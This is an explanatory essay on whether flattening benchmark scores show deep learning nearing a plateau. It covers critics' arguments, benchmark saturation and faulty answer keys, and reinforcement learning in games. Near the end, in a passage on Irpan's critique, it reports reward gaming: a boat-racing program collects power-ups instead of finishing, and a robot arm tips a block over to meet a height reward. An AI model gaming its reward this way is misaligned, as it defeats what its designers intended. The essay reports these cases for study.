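# Do flattening scores on simple benchmarks mean that deep learning is nearing a plateau?

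## The argument that the easy gains are over

Deep learning is a method of building software by training it instead of writing out its rules. Engineers start with a neural network, a program made of simple units connected in many layers, with an adjustable number on each connection. "Deep" refers only to the number of layers. The engineers show the network an example, compare its output with the right answer, and use an algorithm called back-propagation to calculate which way to adjust each number to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network can map pixels to the names of objects, sounds to words, or the screen of a video game to a joystick position.

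Deep learning is decades old, but Gary Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, a critical survey of the field, dates its revival to 2012. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million adjustable numbers on roughly a million labelled photographs. The network, later known as AlexNet, set a new record on ImageNet, a public test in which programs sort pictures into about a thousand categories.

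ImageNet is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with an agreed scoring method, so teams can compare their systems from year to year. A toy benchmark is a small, clean one, often a game, where a program keeps score and practice takes few resources. Practice takes the fewest resources in a simulator, software that imitates a game or part of the physical world, because a system can fail there a million times and use only computing time.

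Neural networks can also learn from things other than labelled photographs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and shifts towards those that bring more reward, without being given the right answers. DeepMind, Google's research laboratory, trained systems to play Atari video games and the board game Go this way. Language models begin with pre-training, a long stage in which the network learns to predict text. The text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it.

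By 2017 deep learning had transformed speech recognition, image recognition and machine translation, and several researchers began to argue that its period of rapid progress was over.

### The argument in steps

None of these critics set the case out in full. Put together from their several versions, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Deep learning's early gains came on tasks with clean rules and nearly free data.
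2. Those gains are flattening.
3. The tasks that remain lack what made the early ones easy.
4. Several limits stand in a row (scarce data, rising cost, weak generalization to new situations, the disorder of real work), so that passing one leads to the next.
5. So a plateau is near.

Much of the argument's strength comes from a selection effect. Researchers like to work on tasks where they can measure progress quickly and easily, and those tasks are usually easy to practise as well. A Go program can play millions of games against itself and use the rules to determine who won each one. But nobody can treat the same patient a million times, and it may take years to learn whether a treatment worked. If the famous successes all come from tasks like Go, their speed is poor evidence of how fast progress will be elsewhere.

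A critic can argue that progress could stall even if no single limit is absolute. Money can buy more computing power, but that power needs data to work on. A simulator may be able to produce the data, but someone still has to show that skills learned in the simulator carry over outside it. Even if they do, a system in an office or on the street has to work where instructions are vague and nobody scores the results. To avoid a plateau, developers would have to solve all of these problems at a price somebody is willing to pay.

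### Four meanings of "plateau"

The word in the conclusion can stand for four different states of affairs, and writers on both sides slide between them.

Scores on a single test flatten whenever the best systems come close to the maximum, and this may mean only that the test has no room left for higher scores.

Returns per unit of input can fall, so that each improvement takes more computing power, data or labour than the last. Suppose that halving a system's errors always takes ten times the computing power. Returns on each dollar then shrink quickly. But if the industry multiplies its computing power by ten every year, errors still halve every year, and an observer who looks only at the systems will see no slowdown.

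A plateau in the proper sense is a lasting slowdown in yearly progress, in which systems of the same broad kind gain new abilities more slowly than before even though people are trying as hard as ever. This is the kind of slowdown that matters for forecasting.

Finally, the method as a whole can reach its limit, so that more computing power and data bring no further gains until researchers change the method. Critics who speak of a "wall" often mean this. Rapid progress today does not rule out such a limit later.

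### Chollet and Marcus on what networks cannot learn

François Chollet, the Google engineer who created the neural-network library Keras, wrote on 18 December 2017 that for most problems where deep learning had brought transformative improvements, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". Marcus quoted the line at the start of his paper a few weeks later.

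Chollet had given deeper reasons for doubt in May 2017, in *The limitations of deep learning*, a post on the Keras blog. He described a trained network as a chain of smooth geometric transformations that maps points in one space (images, say) to points in another (labels). Such a chain can be learned only if a suitable smooth transformation exists and the training examples cover the space densely. He called the result "local generalization", meaning that the network handles inputs close to its training examples but goes wrong on those further away. People are capable of "extreme generalization", adapting to situations they have never been in with little or no new data. To land a rocket on the moon, a network would need thousands or even millions of trial launches, whereas people work out the physics and need one or a few.

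He also argued that for most tasks, either no network of practical size can do the job, or one exists but training cannot find it, or nobody has the data. Adding layers and data would "superficially palliate" some of these problems but not fix the underlying one. As a testable example, he claimed that even with millions of product descriptions paired with the source code that engineers had written for them, one could not train a network to read a new description and produce the code.

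Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, had voiced similar doubts in 2012. His 2018 paper lists ten weaknesses, including the need for large amounts of data, poor transfer from one situation to another, opacity, and the failure to distinguish correlation from causation. He traced many of them to a single source: networks can fill in between known examples but fail outside the range those examples cover. He illustrated this with an experiment he had run in 1997, in which he trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, using only even numbers written in binary. The networks handled even numbers, including some that were not in the training data, but when given 15, they returned 14. A person sees the rule at once, but the last binary digit was zero in every training example, so the networks had not learned that it could be one.

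Marcus cited other researchers' experiments as evidence that newer and larger networks had the same trouble. Researchers at the company Vicarious made small changes to the Atari game Breakout, such as changing the height of the paddle on the screen, and a DeepMind system that had mastered the original game failed. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added one irrelevant sentence to each passage in a reading test, and the average accuracy of sixteen models dropped from 75% to 36%.

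Marcus argued that deep learning suited Go, whose rules never change, but would not suit politics or economics. He thought machine learning contests misled the field in the same way, because organisers supply all the necessary data neatly packaged, which does not happen in real life. He worried less that deep learning would fail than that it would succeed at the wrong things. The field might settle on accessible models that solve easy problems and neglect riskier work with more promise. He concluded that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall" but should remain in use as one tool among several.

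### Piekniewski and Pesenti on data and money

*AI winter is well on its way* (Piekniewski, 2018) bases its argument on a chart, whereas Chollet and Marcus argued mainly from the nature of the method. OpenAI, the AI company, had plotted the computing power behind well-known systems since AlexNet, and enthusiasts took the steep rise as a sign that the field was healthy. By Piekniewski's reading, image classifiers had levelled off at around ten times AlexNet's computing power, and a hundredfold increase brought only a slight further gain. The largest totals on the chart belonged to DeepMind's board-game systems, which used much of their power to generate their own practice games. Most critics don't spell out how the premises connect, but Piekniewski concluded from the chart that extra computing power helps little without at least ten times more data, and that in practice only simulated games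 can supply data on that scale.

Piekniewski treated driving as the test outside the simulator. According to California's records for the previous year, a car run by the chip maker Nvidia could not go ten miles without a human taking over, and in Arizona an Uber test car had recently killed a pedestrian. He predicted an "AI winter", the field's name for a collapse of interest and funding, "perhaps sooner rather than later". Such a collapse can happen without any change in the rate at which systems improve. Some of his evidence also concerned enthusiasm rather than technical progress. He found that Andrew Ng, a prominent advocate of deep learning, had tweeted 0.802 times a day in 2016 and 0.263 times a day in the first months of 2018.

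Jerome Pesenti, who ran artificial intelligence at Facebook and did not oppose deep learning, said in a 2019 talk that companies like Facebook and Google were already reaching the most computing power they could afford for one experiment (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Has a Compute Dependency Problem, Facebook VP Says*). That December, he told Wired that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold every year (Knight, 2019). An experiment might cost seven figures at the time, he said, but it could not go to nine or ten because "nobody can afford that". At tenfold a year, the cost would reach those amounts in two or three years.

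The wall Pesenti described was therefore a limit on spending. He told Knight that larger systems still behaved better and solved broader tasks, and that the field was "still progressing pretty fast". But he thought researchers in most areas now had to get more out of the computing power they had. Someone could agree with him about cost and still reject nearly everything in Chollet's post.

### Marcus against scaling

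Between 2019 and 2022 the debate shifted to language models. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the models' error falls along a smooth curve as their size, training data and computing power grow, with some trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. They called these curves scaling laws, and many people in the field concluded that growth alone would improve the models a great deal.

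Marcus answered in March 2022 with *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, an essay in the magazine Nautilus. He objected that the curves measure how well a model predicts words, which is different from understanding them. He also argued that the curves are observed trends, like the long rise in chip density known as Moore's law, and that such trends can end. He saw early signs that this one was ending, as models even larger than OpenAI's GPT-3 had begun to falter on truthfulness, reasoning, common sense and avoiding toxic language. He wrote that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

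Marcus cited NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game with pictures made of typed characters, as evidence that deep learning had not mastered all games. In a competition at the end of 2021, a program of hand-written symbolic rules beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one. Marcus suspected that this was because the game builds a new dungeon each time, which makes remembered positions of little use. On his account, deep learning's early victories in games had depended on a world that stayed the same, as well as on easy practice and automatic scoring.

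The title of the essay suggests that progress was about to stop, but Marcus has since described its claim more narrowly. Nearly three years later, he wrote that a key point was that adding data and computing power to existing designs would not lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine with human-like flexibility in unfamiliar problems. That leaves open how much the method can do before it reaches its limit. Marcus also told Communications of the ACM that he had coined the phrase "diminishing returns" in this essay, though Chollet had used it more than four years earlier, in a quotation that Marcus put at the start of his own paper.

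### "Noob gains"

In all these versions of the argument, the early gains were easy largely because of the tasks or the money available. "We have achieved Noob Gains in AI", a 2022 essay signed by phdead, then a first-year doctoral student, attributes the ease to the field's inputs instead. "Noob gains" is gym slang for the strength that beginners put on quickly before training becomes hard. The preceding three years had brought fluent text generation, pictures made from descriptions and a leap in the prediction of protein structures. Nearly all these results came from large versions of one design, the transformer, and phdead saw them as one method repeated at larger scale, though to outsiders progress seemed to be speeding up. The essay traced the gains to three sources.

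The most important was hardware. The type of network behind AlexNet was about 25 years old in 2012 and had long seemed impractical. In the meantime chips had become almost a thousand times faster, and the video-game industry had paid for graphics processors that happen to suit the arithmetic of neural networks. All told, phdead guessed, AlexNet ran on equipment perhaps a million times better for the purpose than anything its inventors had. Nvidia then tuned its processors for deep learning. By 2022 much of this was spent, in phdead's view: Moore's law was fading, the largest training runs already cost around ten million dollars, and no company would pay billions for one, so nobody could make models a thousand times larger a second time. (Training budgets later rose far above the 2022 level.)

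Software had improved just as much. Researchers once had to program the underlying algebra by hand and struggled to get it running on graphics processors. Free toolkits later automated this work, and eventually a beginner could run a trained model with one line of code. Better software could still help non-technical users, but it would do little to speed up research, because hardly any research was still held up by software.

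The rest of the gains came from research ideas. Transformers use graphics processors very efficiently. Pipeline parallelism divides one large model among many processors. Self-supervised learning trains a model on exercises made from the data itself, such as guessing hidden words in a sentence, which removes the expense of human labels. All three ideas dated from 2018 or earlier and mainly let researchers apply more computing power to a problem. Such ideas would yield smaller gains once computing power and data grew scarce. phdead acknowledged that someone might find a way to get far more from existing budgets, but this had always been possible and was no reason to expect it soon.

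The forecast was for many advances in less-studied applications and slower growth in the areas that had received the most attention. In the comments, phdead described this as "a chilly fall", short of a full AI winter. One commenter summarized the thesis as the one-time use of a "compute overhang", cheap computing power that had built up before anyone knew what to do with it, and the author called the summary "spot on".

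With this essay added, the critics compare as follows. "In part" means the author asserted the premise with a qualification or only for some areas, and a dash means the author's case does not depend on it.

| Author | Early tasks were easy | Gains are flattening | Remaining tasks are harder | Limits stand in a row | Plateau is near | Main sense of "plateau" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chollet, 2017 | yes | yes, in vision and speech | yes | yes | – | falling returns; end of the method |
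| Marcus, 2018 | yes | in part | yes | in part | in part | end of the method |
| Piekniewski, 2018 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | flat scores; falling returns |
| Pesenti, 2019 | – | in part | – | cost only | in part | falling returns |
| Marcus in Nautilus, 2022 | in part | in part | yes | in part | in part | falling returns; end of the method |
| phdead, 2022 | – | yes, in research ideas | – | yes | yes | slower yearly progress |

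### The first replies

One commenter on the "noob gains" essay accepted that each technique follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off at a ceiling, but proposed that the field advances through a series of these curves. For example, when ordinary processors stopped getting faster, graphics processors took over, and Google's purpose-built chips improved on those. On this view, some of the techniques that everyone will use in a few years probably exist already but are too immature to attract notice, so a survey of mature techniques will always make the field look close to its ceiling. The commenter also doubted that a field popular for only ten years could have used up most of its easy discoveries, as particle physics perhaps has after many decades.

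Another reply drew a more optimistic conclusion from phdead's main observation. If the striking results of recent years needed hardly any new fundamental ideas, then a great deal is possible without them, and a single new idea might support several more years of improvement. Slow progress on fundamentals makes further large results less likely, but the same evidence also lowers the estimate of how much fundamental progress those results require, which makes them more likely.

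A third reader agreed that new designs had become rarer but attributed this to the success of transformers. In this reader's view, transformers were crowding out their rivals because they could model almost anything, which gave researchers less reason to look for alternatives.

Even the commenter who had proposed the series of S-curves largely agreed with phdead about money. Larger training budgets seemed unlikely, though possible if revenue from useful models could pay for bigger ones or if a government stepped in.

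## Why scores on a fixed test flatten

In 2017, Chollet thought image recognition had reached diminishing returns. Around the same time, Constantin wrote in a blog post on deep learning's performance gains that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but later added a correction explaining that raw scores have to flatten near 100% and that error rates did not show the same slowdown. On a logarithmic scale, where every halving of the error rate counts as an equal step, the best ImageNet results had improved at a roughly steady pace from 2010 to 2016, apart from a jump in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

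Scores level off while systems keep improving, partly because no score can exceed 100%. Faulty answer keys, small numbers of questions and years of practice on one format have the same effect.

### Ceilings, faulty answers, small samples and practice

MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows how little room for improvement there is near the top of a scale. By Constantin's figures, the best programs of 1998 misread 0.7% to 0.8% of the digits. The rate fell to 0.4% within five years, 0.23% within fifteen and 0.21% within twenty. The test has 10,000 images, so the last of these improvements amounts to two digits. Progress slowed even on the logarithmic scale, since the second halving of the error rate took far longer than the first. The score alone can't show whether this reflects a limit of the networks or whether some of the remaining digits are so badly written that nobody can say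 what they are.

Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a flawless solver scores 95%, and good systems will cluster just below that score, which can look like a shared weakness. A system can score higher only by giving the same wrong answers as the key, which it might do if it saw the key during training.

The number of questions limits how finely a test can separate systems. On a test of 48 questions, each is worth about two percentage points, and a system that solves half of such questions in the long run will often score seven points higher or lower by luck. Telling apart systems that get 97% and 98% right takes about 1,900 questions at the usual 95% confidence level, treating the two scores as independent samples. Specialists who write hard questions by hand seldom produce that many.

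Unlike the other causes, practice first makes scores rise faster than ability. Developers check their systems against the same test for years, keep the training methods that raise the score, and train on similar material. The questions may also leak onto the web and from there into the training data. Once scores are inflated in this way, later improvements have less room to raise them.

### What small gains are worth on long tasks

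Suppose a system's accuracy on each step of a task rises from 90% to 95% and then to 97.5%. Each improvement halves the error rate and roughly doubles the number of successes per failure. On a chart of accuracy, though, this looks like a slowdown, because the gain shrinks from 5 percentage points to 2.5.

| Accuracy per step | Gain in points | Odds of success | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
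| 90% | – | 9 to 1 | about 7 |
| 95% | 5 | 19 to 1 | about 14 |
| 97.5% | 2.5 | 39 to 1 | about 27 |

If the system gets each step right with probability p, it gets n steps in a row right with probability pⁿ. Setting pⁿ equal to one half and solving for n gives the last column, n = ln 0.5 / ln p. The second improvement is worth more than the first to someone who needs long tasks done, because it adds 13 steps instead of 7.

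*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for how long a task a system can complete at any given success rate. The length falls sharply as the required success rate rises. A system with 97.5% accuracy per step can complete 27 steps half the time, but only about 9 steps four times out of five. The paper also calculates that, for the length at a 50% success rate to double from 4 steps to 8, 16 and 32, accuracy per step must rise from 84% to 92%, 96% and 98%. Task length can therefore grow exponentially while the accuracy curve flattens.

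The growth may not continue. The length keeps doubling only if the error rate keeps halving, and a system whose error rate stays at 2% will remain at about 34 steps. Each halving may also take far more resources than the one before.

The formula assumes that errors occur independently at a constant rate and that the system never corrects them. A system that catches its own mistakes will complete longer tasks than the formula predicts. If errors cluster, the system can do better or worse than predicted. Suppose a system makes no errors on half of its tasks and gets 80% of the steps right on the other half. Its average accuracy is 90%, which the formula converts into 7 steps, yet it completes half of its tasks at any length. Another system might do 49 steps out of 50 perfectly and always fail the fiftieth. Its average accuracy is 98%, but it will never finish a fifty-step task, even if it becomes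 more accurate on the other 49 steps.

Sinha and colleagues also tested real models. To isolate a model's ability to carry out a known procedure, they removed the need for planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In every turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The main runs used two families of freely available models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, which had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

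All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, that would have taken 69 turns. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones before falling below 50%, although their accuracy on the first step had almost no room to improve. This is good evidence that a short test can miss real gains. However, Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had no more than four model sizes in each family.

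Accuracy on each single step also fell as the task went on, so p in the formula was not constant for these models. Accuracy fell partly because the record the model had to read grew longer. To look for another cause, the researchers planted wrong answers in the record at chosen rates. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did at turn 100. They call this effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly tends to follow mistakes with more mistakes. Models with over 200 billion adjustable numbers were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean record, but a faulty record still lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering were unaffected by the planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

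Written reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up the numbers for more than six words at once. Among the reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176, all with at least 80% accuracy. The task is artificial, and Sinha and colleagues regard success on it as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, because real steps vary in difficulty and often allow more than one good plan.

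### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks, most of which came from developers' own reports and widely cited papers. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are near the highest the test allows and so close together that the differences could be due to chance. If the scores are that close but well below the maximum, they call it stagnation, which can result from noisy scoring, a faulty test or a limit in the models.

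One index of saturation is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores. Dividing this gap by its standard error, an estimate of how much it varies by chance, gives a ratio, R. The index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks studied, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, the study's threshold for high saturation, and 14 had an index of at least 0.9.

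The index captures only half of the definition. Because the ceiling is hard to know, Akhtar and colleagues substitute the best score so far, so five models that tie at 40% get the same value as five that tie at 99%. The 29 may therefore include tests on which models are stuck as well as tests on which they have almost no room left to improve, and the two have opposite implications for whether deep learning is nearing a plateau. The count also depends on the settings. When the researchers changed how strongly the number of questions affects the estimated noise, fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five, although the ranking from least to most saturated changed little.

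In an analysis of many properties together, age and size predicted saturation most consistently, with older tests more saturated and larger ones less. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because more questions reduce the estimated noise, which lowers the index for the same gap. Age alone had a weak effect that was not statistically significant. Among benchmarks older than five years, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those up to two years old. Many tests therefore saturate before they are two years old.

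The four private benchmarks were about as saturated as the public ones, but four is too few to measure how much secrecy helps. Tests that experts assembled were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Forty of the 60 benchmarks had documented faults, such as wrong answers or questions that had leaked into training data.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from launch to saturation

The research institute Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 as the hardest part of a larger mathematics test. It consisted of 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians. Some could take an expert weeks to solve. Each problem has a definite answer, often a whole number, and the model submits a few lines of code that return it, so a program can mark it. Two problems are public, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* bases its scores on the other 48.

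Shortly after FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was 6.3%, or three problems, and most leading models had solved none (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, but it led Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think by only one problem, which was not statistically significant, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, but not the same six. For a while, therefore, holding the record was weak evidence that a model was better at mathematics. Larger jumps followed, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

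FrontierMath contained many more errors than Epoch AI had thought. Epoch had estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, it announced in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. The corrected edition came out on 12 June, and Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final share of problems with errors as 42%. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected twelve problems and removed seven, which left 43. If all nineteen faults had caused correct solutions to be marked wrong, a model doing the mathematics properly could have scored at most 62% on the original fifty. Several models scoring 60% would then have seemed to have reached the limit of their ability.

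Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores and left the ranking broadly similar. In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. Since two of the 43 problems are public, that corresponds to 40 out of 41. On 12 September the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported, in 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), that Astra had solved the last problem no AI had solved before and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. AI models went from solving three problems to solving all of them in a little over fourteen months. Scores on this test will now stay flat, whatever happens to the models' mathematical ability.

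### Fast climbs can mislead too

A rapid rise in scores doesn't prove broad ability, because models may have trained on similar or even identical material. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, had both leaked questions and faulty marking. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model solves one if its changes to the code pass a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and stopped using the benchmark as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder, in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, reports that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which pushes scores up. The auditors also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, which holds scores down. That is about 82 problems, or 16%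 of the whole set, so a model that wrote correct code in its own way might have stalled around 84%. As Akhtar and colleagues observe, a plateau at that level would come from the test, not from a limit on what models can do.

FrontierMath raised a similar suspicion, because OpenAI paid for it and has 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20 as a check. If this access had helped OpenAI's models, they should have done better on the 28. GPT-5.4 Pro instead solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 it could not have seen, though Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. The check makes it less likely that the model had memorized particular answers, but it can't detect tuning to the format, because all 48 problems share it.

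The format may also matter a good deal. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post by someone who has helped select problems for mathematics competitions, argues that it is surprisingly hard to write a problem with a numerical answer that calls for as much creativity as a proof. When mathematicians asked AI systems to prove research-level results and paid experts to mark the proofs, Scientific American reported the outcome under the headline *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*. The graders accepted proofs with minor, easily patched flaws, as a journal would. Harvard FAS reports that success rates varied widely between systems and that a few of the proofs were both correct and new. This test can be compared only loosely with Tier 4, since the problems differ as well as the format, but the results give some reason not to read 98% as mastery of research mathematics.

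Astra's other results are uneven as well. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of breaking into software through known kinds of weakness, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. It may have learned about the old vulnerabilities from its training data, or the new ones may be harder. noze adds that, in the tables OpenAI published at launch, Astra came last on Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of expert-written questions from many academic subjects.

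### Flat scores that would count as evidence

Scores that flatten near the top of a test show little except that the test can no longer measure improvement. Scores that flatten at, say, 40% could be evidence of a plateau, but one would first have to rule out faulty questions, like those found in FrontierMath. One would also have to see several generations of models stay at about the same level while developers spent as much on them as before. Even then, it could still be stagnation in the sense of Akhtar and colleagues, who note that models have escaped it before, after changes such as training them to reason at length.

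Scores on one test might also stall because nobody was trying to improve what it measures. The case for a plateau is much stronger if models stall on several new tests that differ in subject and format. In 2018, Piekniewski asked researchers to stop chasing another 0.001% on the old MNIST test and proposed tasks that no system could do: finding mirrors in a picture, matching shadows to the objects that cast them, and counting the lamps in a scene. Scores on new tasks like these start low, so they can reveal a stall that wouldn't show on a test where scores are already near the maximum.

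The next such test already exists for mathematics. On 1 September 2026, days before models saturated Tier 4, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computing and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step. Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and four other leading models solved none.

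A low score in the first month can't show a plateau, because there is no earlier score to compare it with. If models were still at 3% after two or three more generations, that would begin to look like a plateau, but other tests would need to support that conclusion, because part of the difficulty comes from writing the proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled an earlier Erdős problem, the written proof took up 18 pages and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. A model could become much better at mathematics and still use up its budget while translating its proof. The score also depends on the size of that budget. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, costing over $220,000 in total, Astra solved five of the 68 problems.

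## Learning from unlimited play in video and board games

The critics' first premise is that deep learning's early gains came on tasks with clear rules and nearly unlimited data. Games fit that description better than any other field. Between 2013 and 2020, programs went from playing a handful of Atari games well to beating champions at Go and Dota 2 and reaching the top league of StarCraft II. The headline records then stopped, which could mean that the method had reached its limits, or only that researchers had run out of famous games and moved on.

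### How a program learns by playing

Reinforcement learning in a simulator is a loop. The program receives the state of the game (in Atari, the pixels on the screen) and chooses an action, such as moving the joystick left. The simulator returns a reward, usually the change in score, and the next state. The program then adjusts its network slightly, and the loop repeats millions of times.

Adjusting the network is difficult because a good move may pay off only much later. DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN, handles this by estimating a value for every possible action. The value is the total reward likely to follow, with later rewards counting slightly less than early ones. Once the program has acted, it can calculate a better estimate:

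better estimate = reward received + γ × value of the best action in the new state

Here γ is a number just below 1 that discounts later rewards. Suppose the network values a move to the left at 5 points. The program makes the move, scores 1 point, and values its best next move at 6. With γ at 0.99, the better estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 6 = 6.94, so back-propagation raises the network's estimate slightly from 5. Over many games, the network also learns to value the earlier moves that lead to points. The program has to make some moves at random to learn about moves it would otherwise never try.

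*From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) describes how DQN learned 49 Atari games using the same design and settings for every game. It stored its past play and trained on samples of it, and it did far worse when the researchers turned this feature off. DQN beat earlier machine-learning methods on 43 of the games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall so that the ball would bounce around behind the bricks.

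In more than half of the games, DQN scored over 75% on a scale where random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. Atari researchers calculate this percentage as (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score).

### What a game supplies

Besides allowing unlimited restarts and giving a clear score, a game's simulator follows the exact rules of the game, so practice is identical to real play. In a two-player game, the program can also play against itself.

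Arthur Samuel used self-play for checkers in the 1950s and Gerald Tesauro used it for backgammon in the 1990s, both at IBM. A program that plays a copy of itself always has an equal opponent, so even a small improvement affects who wins. A beginner who plays only champions, by contrast, loses every game and can't tell which moves were less bad. Self-play also provides a network with as much training data as the computers can generate.

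Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) reports researchers' doubts about how widely this approach would work. Chelsea Finn, who trained robot arms at Berkeley, pointed out that all the famous results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". Her simulators modeled basic physics but missed the details of touch, so her robots had to practice with a real bottle to learn to screw on a cap. Goals are also harder to define outside games. In chess, a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, but for a self-driving car, someone has to work out a numerical score that accounts for delivering the passenger promptly, obeying the law and weighing human lives in uncertain situations.

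### The records

In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, after training on millions of positions from tens of thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero, presented in October 2017, used no human games. It started from the rules and random moves, learned by playing against itself, and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. Two months later DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which outperformed AlphaGo Zero and, according to Quanta Magazine, quickly learned to beat top specialised programs at chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

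Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder in some ways, because players see only part of the map and make thousands of moves in a game. An OpenAI program beat leading Dota 2 players one against one in August 2017. Its successor, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions in the team game in April 2019, with a reduced choice of characters. Later that year, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of StarCraft II. Although DeepMind had a perfect simulator, it first trained AlphaStar to imitate recorded human games, as it had with AlphaGo, rather than starting self-play from random moves. AlphaStar then improved by playing against versions of itself.

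Progress on Atari was more gradual and is easier to measure. *Rainbow* (2017) combined several improvements to DQN and raised the median score across 57 games to 223% of the human level. But a program can have a high median score and still learn nothing on some games. By 2019 the best programs beat the human benchmark on 51 or 52 of the 57 games and often failed completely on the rest.

Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57* why the last few games were so hard. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player may need hundreds of correct actions before scoring a single point, so random moves almost never lead to a reward. In Skiing, the program learns only at the end that each missed gate added five seconds to its time, and it has to work out which early moves caused the penalties. Agent57 gives itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. It trains 32 ways of playing, from very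 exploratory to purely score-seeking, and a separate component learns which of them to use. Agent57 was the first program to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games.

But that benchmark is modest. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) replaced the tester's scores with human world records. Rainbow's median score fell to 4.2%, and it beat the record in only two games. "Human-level" on Atari therefore means about as good as a competent player, which is much less than AlphaGo achieved at Go.

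### Irpan's critique

Alex Irpan, who worked on robot learning at Google, wrote a well-informed critique of reinforcement learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018), while it was still setting records in games. When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought he was right at least 70% of the time. His first complaint is how much practice it needs. Rainbow's median score passed the human level after about 18 million frames, which at 60 frames a second is 83 hours of play for a game that most people pick up in minutes. The previous record was 70 million frames.

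The comparison is a little unfair to the program. As Kumaran and Hassabis note, someone who starts playing Breakout already knows how a ball bounces off a wall, whereas DQN began with only pixels. But a critic can reply that this lack of prior knowledge is the problem, since people bring knowledge from one task to the next and these programs started with none.

Irpan's second complaint was that programs can earn rewards without doing what their designers intended. In a boat-racing game, a program learned that collecting power-ups earned more points than finishing the race. A robot arm was supposed to lift a red block and stack it on a blue one, but the reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the program learned to tip the block over. Atari games avoid this problem because the aim is to maximize the score.

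Results also varied with luck. Irpan trained a program ten times on one of the simplest tasks, balancing a pendulum, changing only the random starting conditions. Three of the ten runs failed, a result that counted as success in this field. He added that other methods often did better. Ordinary tree search with access to the Atari simulator easily beat DQN, and Boston Dynamics' walking robots used classical control engineering. The best commercial uses of deep reinforcement learning he could find were two Google projects, one to save electricity in data centres and one to design neural networks.

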